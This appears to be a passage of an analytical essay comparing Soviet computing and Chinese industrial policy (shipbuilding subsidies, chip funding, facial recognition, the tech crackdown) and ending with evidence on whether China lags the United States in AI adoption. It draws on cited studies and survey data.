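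Even a finished OGAS would have depended on truthful reports from factories, and managers had good reasons not to supply them. The network's designers were trying to move information faster through a system in which much of it was false. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), an article by Gerovitch, says that computerization left officials with masses of inaccurate data. The article puts the number of documents in circulation at 4 billion a year in the early 1970s and 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure is about eight documents a day for every Soviet citizen, including children, so the two counts almost certainly define a document differently.

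### Stalin's ideologues and the generals' choice

Goodman calls it "something of a myth" that Stalin's regime suppressed computing as a capitalist science, though this is a common explanation for the Soviet lag. Gerovitch's article shows that the government was funding two secret projects to build large computers for the military. One of them produced the Strela, and a descendant of the other became the fastest computer in Europe. At the same time, there was a real campaign against cybernetics. Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked it from 1950, and libraries withdrew its founding book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Researchers learned to say "storage" instead of "memory", in case someone accused them of believing that machines could think.

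The timing also counts against suppression as the main cause. The MESM and the Strela were built during the campaign years. Official opinion turned in favor of cybernetics in 1955, and the gap with the United States grew most in the decade after that. The ideologues' hostility to mathematical economics probably did more harm, because it discouraged research on using computers in planning. But no country was using computers much for such work before Stalin died in 1953, so this can have delayed the Soviet Union by only a few years.

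A second explanation is that the Soviet military didn't press for more computers. Soviet industry gave it priority, and it knew how American forces were using computers in air defense. Yet it used vacuum-tube M-20s until a transistor version appeared in late 1964, several years after American companies had switched. Knowledge of the transistor had spread quickly through the West. Goodman argues that the armed forces could have had better machines earlier if they had insisted, and infers that there "must have been a conscious policy decision".

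Goodman had no documents from the Soviet general staff, so this is an inference. The generals may have failed to see what computers could do, as American forecasters also did at first. But it's hard to believe that a state that could put a satellite into orbit couldn't make a few thousand more transistorized computers. Goodman's point matters for the command argument because a system that gives priority to a few projects will neglect anything its leaders consider secondary. An American general or company president who misjudged computers in 1955 could not stop an insurance company from buying one, while in the Soviet Union the misjudgment of a few officials determined what the whole country would have ten years later.

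### Isolation, by choice and by embargo

The Soviet Union made poor use of the foreign knowledge available to it. It bought a British Elliott 802 computer in 1959, and its specialists read Western journals. But the government restricted foreign travel, so few of them could spend time in a Western laboratory or company and learn the parts of the work that weren't written down. Secrecy at home kept them from sharing what they did learn. Both the travel restrictions and the secrecy were Soviet policies that no Western embargo required.

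The West isolated the Soviet Union further through COCOM, a committee in which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries. By 1971 these limits had kept Soviet industry from buying the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. The CIA thought then that the Soviet Union might have a computer suitable for economic data by 1975 if it could buy that equipment and the know-how to run it. But the first Ryads were in production by 1973. Soviet plants either got Western equipment despite the embargo or managed partly without Western help, so the controls delayed the machines less than the CIA expected. The controls probably affected quality and cost more, since good chips remained scarce for much longer.

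Export controls can't explain why Soviet computers stood idle, because they didn't stop ministries from repairing the machines or training accountants to use them. Thane Gustafson's 1981 study of technology sales and American export controls, *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, likewise found that high-technology imports alone did not enable Soviet industry to innovate independently.

Eastern Europe provides a rough test of whether isolation held the Soviet Union back. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies, one-party rule and COCOM export restrictions, but their engineers had more contact with the West. Goodman thought some of these countries might have more computing capability per person than the Soviet Union, and that this contact was one of the most important reasons. Hungary also came closest to meeting its goals for printers and other peripherals, while the Soviet Union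 perhaps did worst. But Hungary had abandoned compulsory output targets for most firms in 1968, so its success may reflect looser planning as much as contact with the West.

### Planning or one-party rule?

Quotas, assigned customers and the lack of service came from central planning, and they best explain why factories that had computers benefited so little from them. Restrictions on travel and information came more from one-party rule. Central planning and one-party rule are hard to separate in the Soviet Union because the party had political reasons to keep the planned economy. Goodman saw that computers needed thousands of independent service firms working across ministries. If the party allowed such firms and they succeeded, people would ask why other industries couldn't work the same way.

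The Kuomintang ruled Taiwan as a one-party state under martial law until 1987, yet by then Taiwanese firms were exporting personal computers and parts in large numbers. These firms worked in a market economy and had access to American customers and engineers. One-party rule alone clearly does not prevent a country from building a successful computer industry, but because Taiwan was also open to trade, its success cannot be attributed entirely to markets.

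There seems to have been plenty of unmet demand for computers in the last Soviet years. After a 1988 law let cooperatives trade for profit, some quickly made fortunes by importing personal computers and reselling them to state enterprises. Part of the profit came from distorted prices and exchange rates, so it is an imperfect measure of how useful the computers were, but these small traders did find customers whom 30 ministries had failed to supply.

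On this evidence, central planning did the most lasting damage, and isolation made it worse. One-party rule mattered mainly because it protected the planned economy and closed the borders. The leadership's early neglect explains much of the shortage of computers around 1965, but little of their poor use twenty years later, when the leaders were demanding computers everywhere.

### Other Soviet technologies

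The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in many technologies, and computers were an extreme case. *The technological level of Soviet industry* (Cooper, Davies and Jenkins, 1977) compared Soviet and Western technology in industries including steel, machine tools, chemicals, power transmission, computers and weapons. In most of them, the gap had not narrowed substantially over the previous 15 to 20 years, either in the first commercial use of new technology or in its diffusion. NORAD (1969), the American and Canadian air defense command, had judged that the gap was large in many areas and might be growing.

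The Soviet Union did much better in long-distance power transmission than in computers. Its engineers were running 500-kilovolt lines by 1959, several years before American utilities. A few specialists design and operate a transmission line, as they do a rocket. Soviet weapons were also relatively good, partly because military customers could reject bad products. Chemicals and control instruments were weaker. Like the computer industry, these industries had to supply many specialized products to many different users.

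In *Advancing Soviet Technologies*, the CIA made a similar distinction within electronics. It expected central direction to work better for telecommunications and basic computers, where standard equipment is an advantage, than for software and new uses of chips. It observed that Soviet technology tended to advance in spurts toward a fixed target and then stagnate, while Western technology advanced more continuously because customers kept asking for something better. Yet the Soviet telephone network was also poor, which held back attempts to connect factory computers in the 1980s. Central planning was well suited to building such a network, but Soviet leaders had not invested enough in it.

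## What has Chinese industrial policy sped up, and at what cost?

In 2002, when Chinese yards were building about a tenth of the world's ships, Premier Zhu Rongji said that China hoped to become the largest shipbuilding country by 2015. It did so in 2009, six years early. Economists have since worked out fairly well how much of that growth the government caused and how much it spent. They know much less about the same questions for computer chips, on which the government has staked more of its prestige.

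### How a target in Beijing reaches a factory

The central government chooses the industries it wants to grow and often sets a numerical target and a deadline, as its 2025 AI Plus plan does for the use of AI. In 2006 it set shipbuilding targets for 2010 and 2015, and the shipyards met both several years early. But no ministry told each yard what to build or for whom. Unlike Soviet plants, most Chinese firms find their own customers, set their own prices and can go bankrupt. They also keep the extra profit from better equipment, so their managers don't have the reason Soviet managers had to avoid it.

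Local governments issue most of China's industrial policy documents. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a brief from a Stanford University research center, counts 768,000 of them, with 45 percent from provinces, 39 percent from cities and only 13 percent from the central government. Local officials have a personal reason to take part, because their promotion often depends on output and revenue in their area. Sixteen provinces named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2011–2015, and Jiangsu province set up banks to lend to its shipyards. Competition among provinces gets projects started quickly, but it also leads many of them to build the same thing at the same time.

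Beijing has tightened its control since about 2013. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to classify three million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and identified 2013 as the year when central policies began to broaden and local governments began to follow them more closely. It also found overcapacity across whole industries. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) concluded that the turn toward central control reduced local adaptation, often at a real economic cost. Documents record what officials wrote, which may differ from what they did. Still, these results count against the command argument, because Chinese policy seems to have suited local conditions better before Beijing tightened its control.

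Local governments used to rely more on grants, tax breaks and cheap land to support industry, but since 2014 they have increasingly bought shares in young companies through state-run investment funds. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links this shift to a reform of the budget law. According to an investment firm's figures, reported in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, about one in three Chinese startups received direct investment from state-owned institutions between 2019 and 2023.

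China also has foreign links that the Soviet Union mostly lacked. More than 80 percent of the ships went to foreign buyers, who could have ordered from South Korea or Japan instead. In 2019, with help from Shanghai's government, the American carmaker Tesla went from breaking ground on a factory to delivering cars from it in under a year. The factory gave Chinese carmakers a strong rival at home. Competition appears to make subsidies more effective. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that Chinese subsidies raised productivity more when they went to more competitive industries.

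### What the shipbuilding subsidies bought

China did not publish how much it subsidized its shipbuilders, partly because trade agreements prohibit many such subsidies. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, therefore inferred the amounts from how shipyards behaved between 1998 and 2014. They estimated what it cost a yard to build a ship, given its equipment, its backlog of orders and the price of steel. If costs fell after the policy began and nothing else explained the fall, they counted the drop as a subsidy. They estimated the costs of expanding a yard and opening a new one in a similar way, then simulated the industry up to 2050 with and without each kind of support.

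The table gives their estimates of support from 2006 to 2013, in yuan at 2000 prices. The last column is the extra profit that Chinese shipbuilders earn over the whole simulation for every 100 yuan of support. Each of the first three rows assumes that the government uses only that kind of support.

| Support for | Examples | Amount, billion yuan | Extra profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shipyards | Cheap coastal land, quick licensing | 431 | 32 |
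| Production | Cheap steel, export credit | 156 | 50 |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans | 37 | 74 |
| All three together | | 624 ($91 billion) | 18 |

The subsidies came to nearly half of the shipbuilding industry's revenue in those years. By these estimates, they raised China's share of the world market from 29 to 42 percent, while South Korea's fell from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20. China would still have roughly tripled its share from around 2000 without subsidies, so the state caused much of the growth but not all of it. About 70 percent of the extra Chinese production replaced ships that Korean and Japanese yards would otherwise have built.

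The return was low mainly because most of the money helped open new yards. The number of firms that entered the industry rose from 64 to 143, and most of the additional ones were small and inefficient. The timing was also bad, because the government gave out 90 percent of the support between 2006 and 2008, when ship prices were high and existing yards were already close to capacity. In the simulation, support for production and investment returns 38 yuan for every 100 spent during such a boom and 70 during a slump, when it puts idle equipment to work. By 2020, the number of active Chinese yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

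After the financial crisis, the government stopped approving new shipyards in 2009 and later drew up a "White List" of established firms that would get priority for subsidies and loans. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 firms on the list with the 56 that their model ranked as most profitable, and found only 31 on both. The government's list included more state-owned firms than the model's. Limiting support to the model's 56 firms would return 71 yuan per 100 spent, compared with 37 when every firm receives it.

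But China may have subsidized shipbuilding for reasons other than profit. The larger world fleet reduced freight rates, and a rough calculation suggests that this raised China's foreign trade by $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the value of traded goods covers the cost of making them. Limited data suggest that deliveries of naval ships also grew several-fold in the same years, mostly from yards that also built commercial ships. If China's leaders wanted a bigger navy soon, they may consider the waste acceptable.

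The shipyards mostly built ordinary cargo ships with mature technology, so their waste can't be defended as the result of trying several approaches at once, the way the Manhattan Project's can. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that costs fell as a yard, or the industry as a whole, gained experience. The extra yards duplicated one another, and China learned little when they failed.

### The Big Fund and the chip targets

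The government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014. The finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies put about 139 billion yuan into its first phase, 204 billion into a second in 2019 and 344 billion into a third in 2024. The total, about 687 billion yuan, is a little more than the shipbuilding subsidies before adjusting for inflation. The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies, so it can get some of its money back, and it doesn't set their output.

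China's chip production has fallen far short of the targets. The Made in China 2025 plan, issued in 2015, called for domestic suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Analysts commonly applied these figures to chips. The research firm IC Insights estimated that plants in China met about 16 percent of the country's demand for chips in 2020, and that Chinese-owned companies met only about 6 percent.

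Production has grown quickly since then. By the official count, China made 451 billion chips in 2024, about two and a half times as many as in 2018. But a cheap power-control chip counts the same as an advanced processor in this total, which also includes chips made in foreign-owned plants. China also imported about $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, although many left the country again inside phones and computers.

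Some of the money was lost. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC, whose founders had no experience in the industry, promised a 128-billion-yuan plant for advanced chips. A district government backed it and had to take it over in 2020. The company dismissed its staff the next year, before it had produced any chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted in 2020 with debts of about 200 billion yuan. In 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency began investigating the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several executives of the firm that managed its investments. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

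Yet Unigroup also helped create Yangtze Memory, China's most successful maker of the chips that store data in phones and computers. The Big Fund invested in it, and private investors would probably not have financed such a large factory through years of losses. The Big Fund also invested in SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, which was producing 7-nanometer processors for Huawei's phones by 2023. Taiwan's TSMC had started mass-producing comparable chips in 2018.

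State money was probably necessary for China's progress in chipmaking, but it doesn't explain all of it. The chipmaker SMIC used Dutch lithography machines, and the engineer who led its work on advanced chips had come from TSMC and Samsung. American export controls also gave Huawei and other Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, even when they were worse or more expensive.

Wasting money for the sake of speed is easier to justify for chips than for cargo ships. A country that may lose access to foreign chips is more secure with a domestic supplier, even an unprofitable one, so saving a year matters more than it does in shipbuilding. This justifies the money spent on Yangtze Memory, but not the money spent on HSMC, which brought China no closer to making its own chips. The Big Fund doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't calculate a return like the one for shipbuilding.

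### How unrest paid for facial recognition

The Chinese state was mainly a customer for facial recognition, which the police wanted for their own use. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether this demand helped the industry. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

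They first looked at what local police bought after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. The economists therefore used the weather to predict unrest, since a thunderstorm on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China affects whether a local protest happens but has little effect on the police budget. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, roughly 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

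The technology also seems to have helped suppress protests. Weather that usually encourages protests had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI, and about half as much effect where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other agencies made no such difference.

Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The companies had not been speeding up before they got the contract, though the police may still have picked ones that were about to grow anyway. Police contracts also had a larger effect than contracts with other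 agencies in the same areas.

Access to data seems to be one reason. A company that works for the police can train its software on street video that no private firm could collect. An earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), compared companies with police contracts in areas with many surveillance cameras per person to companies with police contracts in areas with few. Over three years, the first group increased its commercial software by 20.2 percent more than the second, and its government software by 51.9 percent more. Because both groups had police contracts, neither the income nor the prestige of working for the police can easily explain the difference.

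These studies are good evidence that the state sped up an industry, although they count products and can't measure their quality. They also support the idea that autocracies adopt technologies faster when those technologies help them stay in power. But the underlying methods came largely from openly published research, much of it done in North America, and the thousands of companies that competed to apply them were not run by the government. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that repression is the main source of China's strength in AI.

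The success may also be hard to repeat with other kinds of AI. Street video is ideal for training facial recognition software but of little use for training a chatbot. Chatbots can also produce text that the censors would forbid.

Most of the harm here fell on the people under surveillance, and a count of software products doesn't include it. Wasted money was a small part of the harm. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, and some may have benefited.

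### Do subsidized companies become more productive?

Ships, chips and surveillance were priorities, so they may not be typical of Chinese policy. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied companies on China's stock exchanges, which have had to disclose their direct subsidies since 2007. Disclosed subsidies rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018, and nearly every listed company received some. The economists estimated each company's total factor productivity from its sales, workers, assets and purchased materials.

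Larger and more profitable companies received more money, but so did less productive ones. Productivity grew slightly more slowly after a company received subsidies. Even money for research or new equipment had no measurable benefit. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy and tended to fall back in the next, which may mean some companies hired people temporarily to qualify.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. Local governments often support struggling companies, which might have declined further without help. The data also leave out cheap loans, cheap land and all unlisted companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that officials rarely pick the most productive companies than that subsidies do harm.

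Economists disagree about whether government grants help small companies. According to Branstetter and colleagues, one group matched companies that received grants from a national innovation fund with similar companies that did not, and found that the grants increased patents, exports and productivity. Another group used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second comparison is more convincing because companies close to the cutoff should be nearly alike, whereas matching can miss whatever made officials prefer one company to another.

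Chinese companies also learn to meet targets on paper, as Soviet managers did. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on a tax cut for companies that spend more than a set amount on research and development. That research found that a substantial part of the reported spending was relabeled ordinary expenses.

*Picking winners in China*, a 2017 study, tested the idea that waste is acceptable if a few subsidized companies become major innovators. Subsidies did promote innovation in higher-technology industries, but they reduced companies' economic performance, and the results did not support the hope that a few companies would have very large successes. However, average effects are a weak test of this hope, because one company like Huawei could make up for many failures and hardly change the average.

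The state invests in AI with the same hope. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did, and that these companies then grew faster. Part of the difference may come from their low starting point, since a company with two products doubles its output by adding two more. Private investors also tended to follow the state. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, found that 71 percent of the AI companies with both kinds of funding had received government money first. This could mean that officials find good companies early, or that private investors value a company more once it has official backing. The brief concludes that it is unclear whether the results justify the size of the investments. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company of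 2025, started with private money from its founder's hedge fund.

Cities also help AI companies pay for compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a Beijing program that covers up to 30 percent of a company's computing costs, with an annual budget of 100 million yuan (about $14 million). That amount may help a startup but is very little compared with the cost of a large data center. In the paper's theoretical model, customers gain more than the subsidies cost only if the companies' own costs are low enough.

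### Stopping an industry

The Chinese government can stop an industry even faster than it can build one. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, the most of any share sale until then. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulators in a speech the month before. He then disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues cite his case in *AI-tocracy* as evidence that even the most successful entrepreneurs in China have no secure rights against the state.

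Over the next two years, the campaign reached much of the consumer internet. Regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba, which Ma had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. They removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York. In July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people that year. Regulators approved no new video games for about eight months. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, although rising interest rates and the pandemic also contributed.

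Some of these measures had reasonable aims. Ant had made very large loans with little of its own money at risk, and American and European regulators were also pursuing large internet companies for abusing their market power. But the Western cases took years and the companies could fight them in court, while the Chinese tutoring companies lost most of their business almost immediately.

Supporters of the campaign could argue that it moved money and engineers from games and shopping into chips and other technologies that matter more to the country. Investment in chips grew in these years, but the Big Fund and American export controls also encouraged it, so nobody can say how much the campaign added. The campaign also made investing in any new industry riskier. Investors can't easily tell which companies the government will consider useful in five years, and the government's promises are no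 more convincing than those of the autocrats who courted internet companies in the 1990s.

The danger is probably smaller for companies whose products the government needs. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the state's demand for surveillance may make its promises to AI companies more believable, because ruining them would hurt the state itself. The government began to ease the campaign in 2022, as growth slowed, and President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a public meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025. Alibaba recovered well enough to release some of the world's most widely used open AI models, but much of the tutoring industry never came back.

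## Is China slower than the United States at putting new technology to use?

In 2023 Jeffrey Ding warned the congressional commission that Americans were overrating China as they had once overrated the Soviet Union. He argued that China produced new technology nearly as well as the United States but was much worse at spreading it. If he is right, a ruling party can give up most central planning and still be bad at spreading new technology, as the Soviet Union was.

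### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He treated some indicators, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, as measures of innovation. He treated others, such as the links between businesses and universities, as measures of how well a country spreads technology. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group.

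| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked two places behind the United States on innovation but 20 places behind on diffusion. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, the United States by 15 places and China by 33.

The choice of indicators probably exaggerates the gap between China's rankings on innovation and diffusion. A country of 1.4 billion people can have three excellent universities and three firms with huge laboratories even if its typical school and firm are poor. Measures of how far a technology has spread usually cover the whole country, so size helps much less. China's income per person ranked around 60th or 70th in the world in 2020. Even if China trails the United States badly, its average rank of 47 on diffusion may be better than that of most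 countries with similar incomes.

Some of Ding's other evidence was old when he presented it. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States, but the index came from a 2017 report. His sources on the slow uptake of cloud computing, robots and industrial software were Chinese studies from 2019 and 2020.

For AI, Ding counted the universities able to train ordinary engineers. He set a low bar of at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities met it, compared with only 29 in China. But the test measures research, and a school can teach people to install and run AI systems without publishing anything. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding himself gave the example of Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong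 and became an expert in managing automated warehouses. Yuan's school would almost certainly have failed the test.

Ding repeated the claim in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, September 2024). He concluded that Washington should worry less about China overtaking it in basic technologies and more about the risks of a "peaking power" in a long economic slowdown. Three months later, in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (EIG, 2024), he called China "very much a fast follower" in AI. The two statements are in some tension, because a country has a diffusion deficit only if it is strong at innovation. If China was only following in AI, slow use of AI there might reflect late or weak products as much as an inability to spread them.

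Ding told The Wire China that low incomes hold China back, because firms in poor inland provinces have little money for expensive software. He also cited weak competition, differing technical standards and a shortage of skills. He thought that China's gradual shift of technology policy toward provincial and local governments was helping, but worried that Beijing's more active role could hamper the use of AI. Fang and colleagues found that local governments have followed central policy more closely since 2013, which suggests that the trend is toward central control rather than local control.

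### Robots, business software and mobile payments

Chinese factories now buy more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. China also has far more factory workers, so analysts usually compare robots per 10,000 workers. For 2023, the federation put China at 470 and the United States at 295, which would mean Ding's claim about robots is out of date.

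China's reported density of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers is hard to believe. China had about 1.76 million robots at work in 2023, so that density implies about 37 million manufacturing workers, while its economic censuses count more than 100 million. With 105 million workers, the density falls to about 167, well below the American level. On the same basis, China installed about 28 new robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, and the United States installed 26. China probably still has fewer robots per worker than the United States but is adding them at about the same rate. That is quick for a country with much lower wages, since a robot saves a Chinese factory less money.

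Business software gives Ding more support. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, valued the Chinese market for software that firms rent over the internet at about 58 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in 2023. Salesforce, just one American seller, had sales of about $35 billion in a comparable year, roughly two-thirds of them in the Americas. Sales exaggerate the gap, because software is cheaper in China and many large Chinese firms prefer to run custom systems on their own machines, but lower prices can hardly explain a difference this large.

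China is clearly ahead in mobile payments. More than a billion people there pay online, mostly through Alipay or WeChat Pay, and even street vendors take payment by phone. Most Americans still use cards in shops. Ding told The Wire China that cheap consumer apps spread quickly where an older system, such as credit cards, never took hold. An American with a working card gains little by switching, so slower American adoption of phone payments is weak evidence that the United States is generally unable to adopt new technology.

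Ding accounts for such cases by separating consumers from businesses. He says China does well with apps that benefit from its large population, and with projects such as high-speed rail whose losses the government will bear. A firm, however, buys industrial software only if it expects a profit. Robots complicate this account, since businesses buy them too. It may be more useful to distinguish technologies by how much a buyer has to reorganize to use them. A welding robot does a known job in a large factory, and a few big makers of cars and electronics can buy thousands. Sales or accounting software has to suit millions of small firms that work in different ways, and many of those firms can hire a clerk for less.

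### How many people use AI?

Microsoft estimates that about one in six people in China use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, while the Chinese government puts the share at more than half.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft adjusts usage data from Windows computers to account for other devices, internet access and population. The table shows its estimates for several economies. The figures for early 2025 come mostly from Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from two news summaries, one in Thai by InfoQuest (2026) and one in Chinese, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

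| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | About 26% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | About 17% | About 19% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
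| China | 15.4% | | 16.4% | |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The Chinese estimate is the weakest in the table. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), Microsoft relied mainly on Windows and its other products, such as the search engine Bing and the assistant Copilot, and lacked consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. Many Chinese people use AI mainly on their phones, through Chinese apps. The measure also leaves out AI features built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

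China's official figure for generative AI users comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, a government agency. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the number passed 700 million, more than 50 percent of the population, by the end of June 2026. The most common use, which 76 percent of users mentioned, was getting answers to questions. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, a Chinese report on the same findings, notes that the total is an estimate and that people used AI assistants and AI office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier.

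Microsoft's figure of 16.4 percent for China is almost certainly too low. That would be about 160 million of the roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, but in September 2025 the research firm QuestMobile counted 172 million monthly users of a single Chinese chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao. Microsoft's trend also looks wrong. Its estimate rose by one percentage point between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the official count rose from 36.5 percent in June 2025 to more than 50 percent a year later.

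Microsoft may also undercount Americans. In August 2025, a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, roughly twice Microsoft's estimate for that half-year. Going by this survey and the official Chinese count, in mid-2026 China reached a level the United States had reached in 2025. The real lag may be shorter than a year, because the Chinese percentage also covers children and old people, who probably use AI less. But the Chinese agency answers to a government that wants the number to rise. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may also count the same as someone who works with it all day.

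### How many firms use AI?

Ding's theory depends more on firms than on chatbot users, and the data on firms are worse. The US Census Bureau surveys a very large sample of American businesses every two weeks. I know of no public Chinese survey with a comparable design.

 

Two private surveys from 2024 cover both countries. The software company SAS commissioned one of them, and the consulting firm McKinsey ran the other.

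| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2025 | Businesses of all sizes with employees | Any use of AI in the past two weeks | | About 18% |
| SAS, 2024 | Managers responsible for AI strategy or data analysis | Any use of generative AI by their organization | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, 2024 | Managers, mostly at larger companies | AI in at least one business function | About 75% (Greater China) | About 82% (North America) |

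The two private surveys disagree about which country is ahead. Even within the SAS survey, the leader depends on the question. The United States led in full implementation of generative AI, with 24 percent of organizations compared with 19 percent in China. The managers who answered mostly worked in places where AI was already being discussed, which is why their figures are several times higher than the Census Bureau's.

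The Census figure counts a restaurant with five employees the same as a bank with 50,000, so it understates how many people work at firms that use AI. The bureau also changed its question in late 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked about any business function, the share rose almost at once to about 18 percent, and it has grown since. The new wording raised the figure more than the previous two years of diffusion had. Comparing the old American figure with a Chinese survey of large companies would suggest that China was far ahead, but the two figures are not comparable.

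### Does regime type predict AI use?

Most of the countries at the top of Microsoft's ranking are democracies. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights around the world, classes 21 of the 25 economies that ranked highest in early 2026 as free. The exceptions are the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Qatar and Hungary. But nearly all 25 are also rich, and rich autocracies do well too. Qatar ranked 10th in the first quarter, and Saudi Arabia rose from 30th to 25th in the second quarter.

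AI use also varies widely among democracies. In the first quarter, it was 48.6 percent in Norway and 22.5 percent in Japan, which ranked 48th. The United States ranked 21st. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the latest edition of Microsoft's report covers 147 economies. Microsoft (2026) concluded from the American case that leading in models and infrastructure is not enough to produce broad use.

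The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that democracy speeds up adoption. The Emirates, an absolute monarchy, ranks first in AI adoption, and Singapore, which has a long history of one-party rule, ranks second. Both have open economies, and neither needed to invent the models its people use. The Emirati government appointed a minister for AI in 2017. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* credits years of public training, including a summer camp on AI, and reports that about 67 percent of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

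Size probably matters at least as much. The Emirates have about 11 million people and Singapore about six million, nearly all of them in cities, so a large American metropolitan area would be a fairer comparison than the whole United States. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the Emirates' population. Most came for work, but many are builders, drivers and cleaners, so 73 percent is surprisingly high. The figure may be inflated because Windows computers tend to belong to office workers, and Microsoft's adjustments may not fully correct for that.

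South Korea shows how fast use can change while the form of government stays the same. Its share of users rose by more than half in about a year, and it moved from 25th to 12th in the ranking. Microsoft links part of the rise to GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that was much better at Korean than earlier ones. Use in Japan also rose as models improved in Japanese. In both countries, better foreign models seem to have raised use by more in a few months than differences between democracies and autocracies could plausibly explain.

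Democracies are much less common at the top of a ranking by growth. Of the 15 economies where the share of users grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, only South Korea, Japan and Mongolia are clearly democracies. The others include Iran, Laos, Belarus, Vietnam and Russia. Most of them started from a low level, so a few extra users produce a large percentage increase, and Microsoft's data for Iran and Russia are limited. Neither ranking adjusts for income, so neither can isolate the effect of regime type.

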